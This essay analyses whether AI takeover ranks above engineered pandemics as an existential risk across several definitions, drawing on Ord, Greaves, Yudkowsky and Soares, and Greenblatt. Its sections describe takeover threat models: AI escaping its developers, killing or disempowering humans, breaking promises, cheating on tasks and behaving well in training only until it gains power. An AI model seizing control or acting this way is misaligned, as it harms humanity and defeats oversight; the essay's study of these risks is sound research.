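# Whether AI takeover ranks first under every definition of existential catastrophe

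## What is being ranked, and the definitions in use

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a loss about as bad as extinction. People who study such threats often rank them by probability over roughly the next century, with a takeover by artificial intelligence (AI) first and an engineered pandemic second. That order depends partly on how likely they judge the two events to be, and partly on how they interpret "about as bad", which varies between authors.

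Suppose AI systems escape the control of the companies that built them and come to run every army, government and large firm. They kill almost nobody, and several billion people go on living with good food and medicine, but no vote or protest of theirs will ever again affect where the world goes. Someone who counts only extinctions or deaths would leave this takeover off a list of existential risks, while someone concerned with humanity's prospects may well call it the worst event in history. The same takeover, at the same probability, can therefore rank first or be missing from the list, depending on the definition of existential catastrophe.

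Writers often leave it unclear which of these they mean. The mathematician Timothy Gowers is an exception. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" only for extinction by AI and counts the stakes in present lives (cutting the probability by 0.1% would save over eight million people in expectation). Others use broader terms. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, reports a December 2024 survey with a single set of probabilities for "extinction or extreme disempowerment", which would include a future where billions of people live comfortably but have no power. The AI researcher Samuel Marks has written of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks in reply which outcomes *are* similarly bad. He means it as a jab, but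 the question is fair, and there are several answers in the literature.

### The events

An AI takeover happens when AI systems that no human group controls seize effectively all power, against their developers' intentions. If a general or chief executive uses obedient AI to seize the world, that is a human takeover. Disempowerment means that humans survive but no longer have any real say over the future. A takeover that spares people causes disempowerment, and so might a slow handover of work and decisions to machines in which nobody seizes power. Replacement by AI means that AI systems succeed humans as the beings who shape the future, whether or not humans survive. Lock-in means that a set of values or rulers, whether human or machine, has become practically impossible to remove.

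An engineered pandemic is one caused by a deliberately modified or constructed pathogen, even if its release is accidental. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) contains the best-known ranking of these risks, was especially worried about gain-of-function research, in which well-meaning scientists make a pathogen deadlier or more transmissible. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord adds that language models may teach more people how to build such pathogens. This blurs the line between engineered pandemics and AI takeover, so a ranking needs a convention to avoid counting the same deaths twice. The natural convention is to classify a catastrophe by who is acting. A pandemic caused by a terrorist with a chatbot's help counts as an engineered pandemic, while one caused by AI systems releasing a virus to seize power counts as a takeover.

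### Four families of definition

**Extinction-only definitions.** The philosopher Hilary Greaves surveys the options in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023). She starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only through the heat death of the universe, so she adds the word "premature". She also argues that the species boundary has no moral importance of its own. It need not be a disaster if *Homo sapiens* evolved into something else, or gave way to beings with the same intelligence and capacity for well-being. Her revised definition is "the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". If AI systems killed every human but were themselves conscious and went on to thrive, that would be an existential catastrophe under the first definition but not under the second.

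Everyone understands what extinction means, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, recommend using the term "extinction risk" wherever it will do. They also give the standard example of why a definition limited to extinction is too narrow. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, with no chance of escape, and lasts for thousands of years until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and the last humans starve. An extinction-only definition counts the eruption as the catastrophe, although the regime did most of the damage when it took power. A takeover that keeps humans as comfortable dependants raises the same problem. If they died out 900 years later, estimates of extinction risk for this century would not include their extinction.

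**Death-toll definitions.** These definitions count an event as an existential catastrophe if it kills a set share of people within a set time, for example 10% within five years, which today would mean roughly 800 million deaths. Forecasters like such thresholds because people can eventually check the forecasts. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance that AI causes losses ranging from a thousand lives or a billion pounds to a tenth of the world's population. Nobody could score a forecast of extinction afterwards, but the smaller losses are observable and may carry information about the larger ones.

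A death-toll threshold doesn't directly measure permanent loss, since humanity could lose a tenth of its members and recover within a few generations. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse of civilisation as existential only if it is global and irreversible, and calls a global collapse that humanity can reverse a "global catastrophe". By that standard, a death-toll definition is a proxy, useful to the extent that very large death tolls go together with permanent loss. That link is at least plausible for pandemics, but it fails for a takeover that causes permanent loss without killing anyone.

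**Potential-based definitions.** Most of the literature uses one of these. Bostrom introduced the concept in *Existential Risks*, writing of outcomes that would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His 2013 definition covers premature extinction and the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development. Ord's 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", which Greaves treats as essentially equivalent to Bostrom's, since extinction also destroys potential. Ord sorts the cases into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a dystopia from which it never escapes. The comfortable takeover would belong in the last category, if any. "Dystopia" is a slightly odd label for a world in which nobody is suffering, but the takeover is a candidate because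 of everything that humans could no longer go on to do.

Bostrom and Ord both mean "humanity" to include worthy successors. Bostrom chose "Earth-originating intelligent life" because he saw no reason to think that the biological species concept matches what people have reason to value. If humanity modified itself until it could no longer interbreed with present-day people, that alone would not be a catastrophe. Ord refers to humanity because humans are the only beings known to respond to moral argument, and he says the term should also cover any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Whether a takeover destroys humanity's potential therefore depends on what the AI systems are like and what they do, not just on whether humans are in charge afterwards.

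**Expected-value definitions.** Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose counting any event that destroys much of the future's expected value, meaning the average value of the possible futures, weighted by probability. They reach this definition by giving humanity a slight chance of escape in the totalitarian example. Denying that the regime's arrival is an existential catastrophe seems wrong, because people have the same reasons to prevent it as before. But calling it one is awkward if humanity later escapes, because the loss was not permanent. They conclude that potential is a matter of degree. Under their definition, the regime's arrival counts immediately, and if the remaining hope of escape later disappears, that is another existential catastrophe.

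Greaves adopts the same idea, adds that the loss must be permanent, and makes it exact. Let V be the value of the future, X the immediate and painless extinction of humanity, and α a large fraction. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E_C(V) > α × [E(V) − E_X(V)]

where E(V) is the expected value as things stand, and E_C(V) and E_X(V) are the expected values supposing that C or X happened. In words, the event must cost at least a large part of what immediate extinction would cost. Some invented numbers show how this works for the comfortable takeover. Put extinction at 0 and humanity's present prospects at 100. If a future of well-kept, powerless humans, together with whatever the AI systems make of the rest of the universe, is worth 8, then the takeover costs 92 out of 100 and counts on any ordinary choice of α. If the AI systems build something worth 70, it costs 30 and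 does not count.

Greaves uses a case called Secret lock-in to show a difficulty with the phrase "supposing that C happened." A dictatorship takes over the world, and powerful AI makes it permanent, but only the inner circle knows this. Everyone else reasonably hopes it will fall. If people later discovered the truth, their estimate of the future's value would fall sharply, and a definition that updates on the discovery would class the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this verdict unattractive, though not absurd. She avoids it by asking what the event would cause, an approach philosophers call counterfactual imaging. Discovering the lock-in doesn't cause it, so the discovery isn't classed as a catastrophe. The same problem could arise after an AI takeover, because people might believe for generations that the machines will hand power back.

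The table applies the definitions to three cases. Each entry follows from the definition's wording and includes any conditions the wording leaves open.

| Definition | AI takeover; billions live on, comfortable and powerless | AI kills all humans; conscious AI successors thrive | Engineered pandemic kills a fifth of humanity in two years; civilisation recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of the human species | No | Yes | No |
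| Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life | No | No | No |
| Death toll of 10% within five years | No | Yes | Yes |
| Destruction of long-term potential | Yes, if permanent and if the AI systems are not worthy successors | No, if they are worthy successors | No |
| Loss of a large fraction of expected value | Yes, if the AI systems' own future is worth little | No, if their future is worth about as much | No, unless it leaves long-run prospects much worse |

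An obvious weakness of the evaluative definitions is that they depend on what one considers valuable. In the forum thread announcing Cotton-Barratt and Ord's report, *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one commenter complained that the definition puts the whole burden on the word "value", and that for a devout Christian, proof that Jesus was a hoax might then qualify as an existential catastrophe. The reply was that what counts does depend on one's moral framework, that this seems appropriate, and that the extinction definition has the advantage of avoiding the problem. But ethics still matters to whether an early extinction would be enormously bad, which Greaves notes is disputed. The claim follows easily if the goodness of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives, and much less clearly on views that value making people happier but not creating additional happy people.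 Someone who holds a view of the latter kind can still agree on what extinction is, but loses the standard of comparison in "about as bad as extinction".

### Ord's ranking

In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals are not the ones its developers intended), 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. A published, machine-written abstract of the interview by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, gives 1 in 10,000 for natural pandemics, so nearly all of the pandemic risk comes from engineered ones. The same abstract wrongly describes Ord's overall figure of 1 in 6 as the chance of "human extinction". For AI, this error could matter a great deal, because Ord's 1 in 10 covers the destruction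 of humanity's potential by any route, not only extinction.

These estimates are Ord's own judgements, and he warned readers not to treat them as objective or precise. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes him as saying that they are meant "to show the right order of magnitude". He usually rounded to the nearest factor of ten, and his estimate for AI is only three times his estimate for engineered pandemics, so the order of the top two is much less certain than their placement above nuclear war.

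Fodor's (2020) review of the book argues that Ord dramatically overestimates both risks. If he overestimated them by similar factors, their order would not change. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (reposted in 2026) objects to making such estimates at all, arguing that no validated model or method supports them. The essay is about AI, but the 1 in 30 estimate for pandemics is also a judgement. Even if these criticisms are right, one can still ask how a given person's ranking should change when the definition changes, because that is a question about consistency.

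Ord gave no new figures in the February 2024 talk. He said none of the risks had "moved that far", given how coarsely he had rounded. He thought climate risk was down and nuclear risk up, and saw no clear direction for pandemics or AI. For pandemics, he weighed the speed of the Covid vaccines against disappointing spending on biodefence. On AI, he was somewhat reassured that language models, unlike the game-playing systems of 2019, were not inherently agents pursuing goals, but he worried about the race among large technology companies.

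Some of that comfort has since gone. In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), a podcast interview, Ord said that further training by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for success at a task, had made the models more like agents again. His book had called AI the most speculative major risk, but he now described the case as "certainly less speculative". However, according to the summary of *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thinks artificial general intelligence could easily be more than a decade away. A delay of that length should not change a hundred-year estimate by much. These remarks affect the argument for the 1 in 10 estimate, but they do not include a new number.

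### Separating the event from the definition

A threat's probability under a definition is the product of two quantities:

P(catastrophe under the definition) = P(event) × P(event meets the definition, given that it happens)

The chance of an AI takeover this century is what it is, however anyone defines existential catastrophe, and so is the chance of an engineered pandemic. A change of definition alters only the conditional probability, and it does so for both threats. AI therefore ranks first under a definition exactly when

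P(takeover) ÷ P(pandemic) > P(meets it, given a pandemic) ÷ P(meets it, given a takeover)

Under an extinction-only definition, the estimates for both AI takeover and pandemics should be lower, because many takeovers might leave people alive and only a very unusual pandemic would kill everyone. The usual mistake is to lower only the AI estimate. Which estimate falls further is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the definitions alone.

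Ord's numbers are already products of this kind. If nearly every takeover would destroy humanity's potential, his 1 in 10 is also roughly his probability of a takeover. The probability of an engineered pandemic must be higher than his 1 in 30, since most such pandemics would fall far short of an existential catastrophe. Multiplying each of his figures by the share of those catastrophes in which everyone dies gives extinction-only figures. A forecaster who wants to rank threats by deaths has to go back to the underlying events, because the 1 in 30 excludes a pandemic that kills a fifth of humanity and then ends.

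Under the expected-value definition, whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how broadly one describes it. Suppose that a takeover has a 60% chance of ending in extinction and a 40% chance of turning out fine. Treated as a single event, it reduces expected value by 60%, so if the threshold is one half, every takeover counts. If takeovers are divided by outcome, only the 60% that end in extinction count. Now suppose that an engineered pandemic has a 1% chance of killing everyone and no other lasting effect. Treated as a single event, it reduces expected value by 1% and never counts, but if such pandemics are divided by outcome, one in a hundred does. Broad descriptions therefore favor AI in the ranking, and a fair comparison divides both events by outcome. Even then, people may disagree about which takeovers qualify. Greaves points out that "unaligned AI takeover would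 be an existential catastrophe" could be true on one reasonable set of beliefs and false on another.

Disagreements about the ranking can come from either quantity, and often come from both. In *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process that?*, Broad and Metz quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who compares an AI and a virus that each escape and kill millions, and says that "it is no contest. The worry is the virus." A virus could kill millions without coming anywhere near causing extinction. Etzioni also thinks that dangerous AI is "very far away", a claim about the event that would lower AI's place under every definition in the table.

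## The view that AI comes first whichever definition is used

Etzioni's comparison stops once the AI and the virus have each killed millions. People who rank AI first under every definition put more weight on what happens afterward. The virus dies out and the survivors start to rebuild, but the AI remains. It may try to get rid of the survivors, or it may just have other uses for the land they live on.

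The best-known holders of this view are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) to stop people from building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms humans at practically every mental task. They did not set out to rank threats, but their arguments and those of a few allies together make a case for putting AI first under each definition. An AI could kill everyone, whereas a pandemic would leave survivors. If an AI did leave survivors, they would never regain control of humanity's future. A violent takeover would also pass any death-toll threshold in use.

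### Killing the last survivors

Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, explains why many longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) have thought that misaligned AI is by far the most likely cause of human extinction. Humanity is fairly resilient, even to shocks that kill the vast majority of people, so a natural disaster would probably leave someone alive. But a misaligned AI with humans in its way "might take a more intentional approach to wiping us out".

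Killing everyone is much harder than killing almost everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the academic literature, points out that a catastrophe would have to kill virtually all humans in every environment they inhabit, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or reproduce. Epidemics brought by European colonists killed an estimated 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas but did not wipe it out. A pandemic that killed 99.9% of today's eight billion people would leave eight million alive.

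A pathogen cannot seek out survivors. It spreads by contact, so it runs out of hosts as people die or hide, and it may never reach an island that closed its ports in time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred isolated groups survive the first year and each has only a 5% chance of surviving what follows. If their fates are independent, the chance that all hundred perish is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. An AI that hunts survivors would link those fates, because whatever lets it find and kill one group will probably work on the next.

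The argument requires a threat that can reach every refuge, and a threat might do so without intentions. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a possible biological example, mirror bacteria, which scientists could in principle build from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. A group of leading biologists warned in 2024 that these might evade the immune systems of humans, animals and plants. The people who release a pathogen can also have aims. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill everyone except its own few thousand members. But a cult has to survive its own pandemic before it can look for other survivors, whereas an AI cannot catch the disease. Overall, ÓhÉigeartaigh's review supports this contrast between pandemics and AI. He finds it unclear how plausible pandemics are as a cause of extinction, and he calls the loss of control of a highly capable AI the scenario "most directly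 linked to human extinction", though he notes that many research leaders consider it highly unlikely.

AISafety.info's *Defeat may be irreversibly catastrophic*, part of an introductory series on AI safety, gives two reasons why an AI able to kill everyone might do so. It might kill people deliberately because they are a threat, for example because they could build a second powerful AI to compete with it. Or it might kill them incidentally, by capturing all the Sun's energy, changing the composition of the atmosphere, or using the Earth's surface for building materials. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that very smart systems would rearrange the world for their own purposes and "we die as a side effect". *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that the planet would become a technological artifact, and that humans, however resilient, cannot live inside most possible artifacts.

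The two reasons apply at different times. Humans threaten an AI most in the early stages, when it is least able to kill them all. Later, as AISafety.info concedes, humanity may be no threat at all, though it would then be extremely easy to kill. So once the AI can kill everyone, the case for extinction rests mainly on side effects, which kill everyone only if the AI doesn't care enough to prevent them.

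In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares takes up the objection that horses are still around although cars replaced them. He agrees that they are, because some people enjoy having them. An AI that cared about humans in that way would spare them too, but he doesn't think anyone knows how to build one. Some people hope that comparative advantage would make humans worth keeping, since two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. Soares and Yudkowsky don't expect this to help. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky replies that the principle does not show that humans could do more with Earth's sunlight than a superintelligence could. The textbook arithmetic also assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, which is the point in dispute.

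Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* that an AI that cares only a little about human survival might still keep humans alive, since doing so would take a minute share of the resources available to it if it spread into space. Its motive could be slight kindness, or the expectation that somebody else, such as an alien civilisation, would reward it for keeping them alive. He thinks extinction is possible after a takeover but less likely than not.

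Soares replied to both suggestions. He expected that any weak preferences an AI had about humans would get distorted, and that the people now alive would probably not be what best satisfied those preferences. He thought the alien scenario was too specific to deserve much probability, and that most versions of it (for example, the AI stores copies of people and sells them later) involve a step that most people would call death. He was happy to acknowledge the caveat, but didn't think it was worth adding to every explanation of the basic danger.

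Yudkowsky and Soares develop the first reply in *Won’t AIs care at least a little about humans?*, one of the book's online supplements. Humans who want to preserve nature might still edit out the parasites that eat other animals alive if they had the power, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit humans. It might also grant every wish until someone wished for humanity's destruction, hold people to the moral values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or decide that all animals count about equally and build a paradise for nematodes. They use these examples to illustrate how narrow the target is, not as predictions.

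In several of these futures, though, people are still alive. A humanity stuck forever with the morals of the 2020s may have suffered a terrible loss, but it has not gone extinct. The examples are good evidence that an AI that cared about us slightly would not secure a good future, but much weaker evidence that it would fail to keep anyone alive. Under an extinction-only definition, only survival matters. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call all such scenarios remote and find it overwhelmingly more likely that the AI uses up the Earth and everyone dies. They compare the book's title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison. Nobody would think the warning was wrong because it omitted the chance that a brilliant doctor might save the friend but leave them paralysed from the neck down.

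Others think survival is much more likely. The philosopher William MacAskill, commenting on Hutchinson's post, wrote that the human species continues in most worlds where AI disempowers humanity. Even if he is right, AI could still rank first, because the comparison depends on each threat's extinction share, the probability that everyone dies given that the catastrophe has happened. If humanity survived half of takeovers, their extinction share would still be far above that of pandemics on almost anyone's estimate. AI can therefore rank first even if extinction is much less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares's title requires.

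### Survivors who cannot recover

AISafety.info argues that the future would be lost even if the AI left people alive. A pandemic or even a nuclear war would probably leave part of civilisation standing, and later generations could flourish. An AI that took over for its own long-term purposes would stay in control and keep reshaping the world to suit them, so the survivors could never rebuild. Soares, in his reply to Greenblatt, took it as common ground that a rogue superintelligence would ruin the future permanently and leave humans, at best, as "something like zoo animals". Greenblatt's wording was milder, but he agreed that the future would probably be much worse even if nobody died.

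MacAskill's comment adds something to this contrast. He thinks that even if a biological catastrophe killed every human, another technologically capable species would probably evolve while the Earth remained habitable. An AI in control could prevent that as well. (MacAskill draws a different moral, because he expects the AI to carry on a civilisation of its own.)

AISafety.info calls permanence an inherent feature of an AI takeover, but an AI could seize power and later lose it to a rival AI, or its goals could drift as it modified itself. Neither would necessarily return power to humans, and a potential-based definition requires the loss of potential to be permanent, whoever is ruling. Hutchinson is generally sceptical that anything done now has predictable effects in the very long run. She notes that dictatorships have often ended with the dictator's natural death, and that new technology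 has repeatedly upset the balance of power. An AI does not die of old age, and after a takeover it would presumably control the research that might otherwise unseat it. Her doubts therefore seem to apply less to an AI takeover than to most other attempts to lock in the future, including those by human rulers.

The bigger assumption is that whatever the AI builds is worth little. Yudkowsky and Soares defend it in *Losing the Future*. They argue that the main reason to expect some feature of minds to exist in the distant future is that something powerful wants it to. Humans would want a future with consciousness and happiness in it. An AI would probably have no such preference, and it might not need consciousness for its work, just as Deep Blue played chess well without feeling pleasure or pain. In another supplement, *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*,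 Soares imagines an AI that fills galaxy after galaxy with elaborate puppet shows that nobody is there to watch.

They call this a guess. If forced to give a number, they put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. On the earlier scale, extinction is worth 0 and humanity's present prospects are worth 100. Suppose an AI future without consciousness is worth 0 and one with consciousness is worth at most 100. The expected value after a takeover is then below 50, so the expected loss is more than half the loss from extinction. This counts as an existential catastrophe if the loss threshold (the fraction of value that must be lost) is one half, but it might not if the threshold is nine tenths. If each takeover is instead judged by its actual outcome, some will not count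 even at one half.

Yudkowsky and Soares would say that 100 is far too generous, because a universe tiled with tiny brains in constant pleasure would still be a tragedy compared with what could have been. They deny that this is human chauvinism, saying that they value strange and alien minds and would be glad if humanity one day created some. But most possible minds do not share that tolerance, and one that gained absolute power would probably use it to prevent any other kind of civilisation from existing. Some AI researchers think that replacement by AI would be no great loss. The argument from permanence does not address their view, because they dispute whether the permanent outcome would be bad.

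### Counting deaths

A violent takeover would easily meet a threshold of 10% of humanity killed in five years. Greenblatt lists several ways it could kill that many people. Mass killing might help the AI take over or hold on to power afterwards, and the industrial expansion that followed could kill people by default, perhaps by boiling the oceans. By comparison, even the 1918 influenza pandemic would have fallen short of the threshold, since it killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population, according to ÓhÉigeartaigh.

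A commenter on Hutchinson's post suggested that a takeover would probably kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%, and that it is hard to see how one would kill a share in between. If so, AI's rank depends on how often a takeover is violent, and the exact death threshold makes little difference.

Under a death-toll definition, a bloodless takeover doesn't count, however complete the loss of human power. If an AI took control quietly and killed people for their land only twenty years later, there might be hardly any deaths in the five years after the takeover, so it might not count either, although a forecaster who starts the clock with the killing would include it. Greenblatt points out that failed takeover attempts could also kill many people. An AI that killed a billion people and then lost would meet the death-toll definition without having taken over, and anyone ranking the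 risks has to decide whether to count such cases under AI.

The case for ranking AI first is therefore weakest when catastrophe is defined by death toll. An engineered pandemic could kill a tenth of humanity without having any intentions or reaching the most isolated survivors. Under this definition, AI's greater ability to kill the remaining survivors gives it no advantage, and it doesn't matter whether the damage is permanent. AI would come first only if violent takeovers are more likely than very large pandemics, which the arguments above don't establish.

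### Whether a takeover happens

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Adler notes that the book's central argument depends on someone building superintelligence. If progress tapers off first, superintelligence will not kill anyone. The arguments about survivors and permanence are also conditional. They concern how bad a takeover would be, so someone can accept them and still think a takeover is extremely unlikely.

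Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, separate the two issues. Their argument for AI risk has one premise saying that AI systems will become extremely powerful, and another saying that if they do, they will destroy humanity. (By this they mean extinction, near-extinction or the loss of meaningful human choice. They exclude a world in which AI systems hold political control but leave people free in their personal lives, so the comfortable takeover might not count.) Humanity survives if either premise fails, and they describe four ways that could happen:

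- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
- Humanity bans the research.
- Powerful AI systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
- People can reliably detect and disable the systems that would.

Destruction requires all four safeguards to fail, so its probability is the product of their chances of failure, each conditional on the earlier ones having failed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives each safeguard a 90% chance of holding if the earlier ones have failed. The probability of destruction is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000. Suppose this person also agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that every takeover would kill everyone. If they think that an engineered pandemic has a 1 in 50 chance of killing a tenth of humanity this century, and that one such pandemic in a hundred would kill everybody, their probability of extinction by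 pandemic is 1 in 5,000, twice their figure for AI. Someone who holds the same views about takeover and pandemics but gives each safeguard only a 50% chance gets 1 in 16 for AI, more than 300 times the pandemic figure.

Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who rules out significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these safeguards, since each faces its own difficulties. A ban, for instance, would require the whole world to give up something that each country and company has reasons to pursue. But their argument covers a few thousand years. Over a century, it is easier to believe that science will hit a barrier or that a ban will last.

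Hutchinson gives another reason for a lower estimate. Ten years ago it seemed plausible that AI would not understand human goals at all, but present systems can work out what someone wants from a brief, vague request. Where their goals do diverge from ours, the result is often intelligible, such as cheating to complete a task. She thinks this is one reason longtermists now worry relatively less about extinction. Yudkowsky and Soares are not persuaded, because an AI that behaves well 95% of the time in training may do so for reasons that stop applying once it has the power to reshape the world.

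Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI to kill everyone, with very high probability, unless the international community intervenes to stop the AI industry. They base this estimate on claims about how companies train AI and how hard they are racing, which are separate from their view of how bad a takeover would be. If governments intervened and the halt held for a century, engineered pandemics might well rank first, and Yudkowsky and Soares would not have to revise that view.

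## The view that most takeovers would leave humans alive

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that if an AI held effectively all power and had no reason of any kind to keep people alive, everyone would die, probably as a by-product of its industrial growth. Soares defends this conditional claim in *But why would the AI kill us?*, which is about an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. Greenblatt doubts that an AI would be that indifferent. He thinks sparing people would take so few of its resources that a very faint motive could be enough, and that the AI would more likely than not have such a motive.

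*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction and would be expected to kill about half of the people now alive. It describes itself as low-effort and its subject as very speculative. But it shows how it builds these estimates from three ways a takeover could kill people, so readers can see which guesses matter most.

### How Greenblatt reaches 25%

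Industrial expansion contributes the most to the risk of human deaths. Greenblatt gives an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive through the expansion, and a 20% chance that such a motive would not suffice. The motive therefore exists and works in 0.85 × 0.8, or roughly 70%, of takeovers. He lowers the 20% to 15% because he sees a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, which would overcome most of the obstacles. The risk falls a little further because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. He ends with a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

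He doesn't explain why 10 of those 25 points are cases with survivors, but a simple reading fits the numbers. The 15% equals the chance that the AI has no motive to spare anyone, in which case it follows from his premise that everyone dies. The other 10 points would then be mostly cases where the AI cares a little about people but does a poor job of sparing them.

The takeover itself could also kill people, especially if the AI is too weak to be sure of beating humanity without mass killing. Greenblatt thinks it could kill almost nobody or most of humanity. Assuming that expansion does not kill everyone, he guesses that the takeover kills 25% of people in expectation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction.

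Lastly, the AI might want people dead, or want to do something to them that amounts to killing them. Humans feature heavily in training, so an AI could end up with a strange preference about them. Greenblatt thinks an AI that reflected on its values would probably drop such a specific preference, and he gives this route an 8% chance of many deaths and a 4% chance of extinction.

Adding the extinction figures gives 15 + 4 + (0.85 × 5), or about 23%, close to his rounded 25%. He expects about 35% of people to die in the other 75% of takeovers, which adds roughly 25 percentage points and brings expected deaths to around half of all people.

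Greenblatt's definitions affect these figures. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead within 300 years. Death includes being changed without consent into a very different person, so he would count it as extinction if an AI rewired every brain on Earth to adore it, even if everyone's body stayed alive and healthy. But people who agree to become uploads (software that runs a scan of their brain) count as alive, even if no biological humans remain. Counting living bodies could therefore give more or fewer survivors than his definitions do.

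In the discussion under *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he later raised his estimate of the chance that rapid expansion kills more than half of humanity to about 35%, and of the chance that it causes something effectively like extinction to about 25%. Much of that change came from uncertainty about what should count as extinction. If his figures for the other two routes still stand, the extinction share rises to 25% + 4% + (0.75 × 5%), or about a third.

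### What sparing humans would cost

Almost everything an expanding AI could use is far from Earth. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a 2025 essay arguing that humanity will probably survive without power, puts the number of reachable galaxies at about four billion. The expansion of the universe keeps carrying distant galaxies out of reach, so the later the AI starts, the fewer it can reach. Greenblatt thinks keeping humans alive would probably set the AI back mainly by delaying its expansion.

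He guesses that keeping people alive would delay the AI by less than a year, probably less than a month, and lose it well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. The AI could build at full speed until it had enough industry to make shelters, then move people into them before carrying on, pausing if the environment became deadly in the meantime. Looking after people from then on would take almost none of its resources. Even giving them a whole star would take less than one part in 10^20, if the AI were patient enough not to mind which star it gave up.

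Preserving the Earth as well would take more of the AI's resources, though Greenblatt still estimates less than a billionth. Keeping humans as uploads would take less, perhaps a trillionth. An AI that wanted to use as few resources as possible might therefore keep humans in shelters, or as software, and destroy all other life on Earth.

William MacAskill makes a similar argument in his comments on Hutchinson's post, but considers only the solar system's resources. He estimates that all of present civilisation uses about 1 part in 10 trillion of them, and that the species could survive on a small fraction of that. Nobody in this dispute thinks that keeping humans alive would take a large share of the available resources. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky calculates that Earth intercepts about 0.45 billionths of the Sun's light, and that a small part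 of that, 800 gigawatts, would be enough to run every human body.

MacAskill suggests that an AI might keep humans alive out of concern for them, out of nostalgia, to honour promises it made to get some people on its side, or to run experiments on them. He adds that only a tiny fraction of AIs would need to care about keeping humans alive, though the other AIs would have to let them act on it. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the point about promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, a supplement to their book. They argue that an AI would not have a human sense of honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

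Greenblatt puts more weight on what outsiders might offer the AI in return for sparing humans. The AI might make deals with aliens it meets. It might also engage in acausal trade, which means doing what distant beings would want, without ever contacting them, because it expects them to do the same in return. Or it might suspect that it is inside a simulation whose operators reward mercy. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the simulation idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. When asked how much of his optimism came from each source, Greenblatt said maybe 60% from trade and 40% from the AI's own kindness. He put the chance that trade would give AIs enough reason to spare humans at about 75%, on the large assumptions that the AIs care about such trades and that nobody else offers more for a different outcome.

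### When a small motive would fail

Greenblatt describes three situations in which an AI would care slightly about human survival and let most people die anyway. The AI might be so impatient that a month's delay would lose it far more than a millionth of what it valued, though he notes that such an AI would also have less to gain from a takeover and more reason to accept a deal with humans. Several AIs might be in an industrial race that they could not agree to slow down. A competitor that delayed by a month could lose a large part of its eventual share, while an AI that already owned everything would lose almost nothing. Or the AI might never act on its slight preference for keeping humans alive. People and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities unrelated to the rest of their work, though an AI running a vast industrial project might be better at it.

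A small motive to spare humans would also do little to prevent deaths by the other two routes. An AI that needed to kill a billion people to take over would not hold back for something it valued at a billionth of its resources.

Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not leave Earth its sunlight just because it could easily do without it. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion when Yudkowsky wrote. The sunlight that reaches Earth is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of that fortune, and Arnault will not send you $77 just because he wouldn't miss it. Yudkowsky was answering people who thought the size of the solar system would protect humans whatever the AI wanted. He agrees that Arnault could spend $77 on anything he liked, but says that whether he does depends almost entirely on what he wants. Greenblatt could accept the whole analogy, since his argument also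 depends on what the AI wants.

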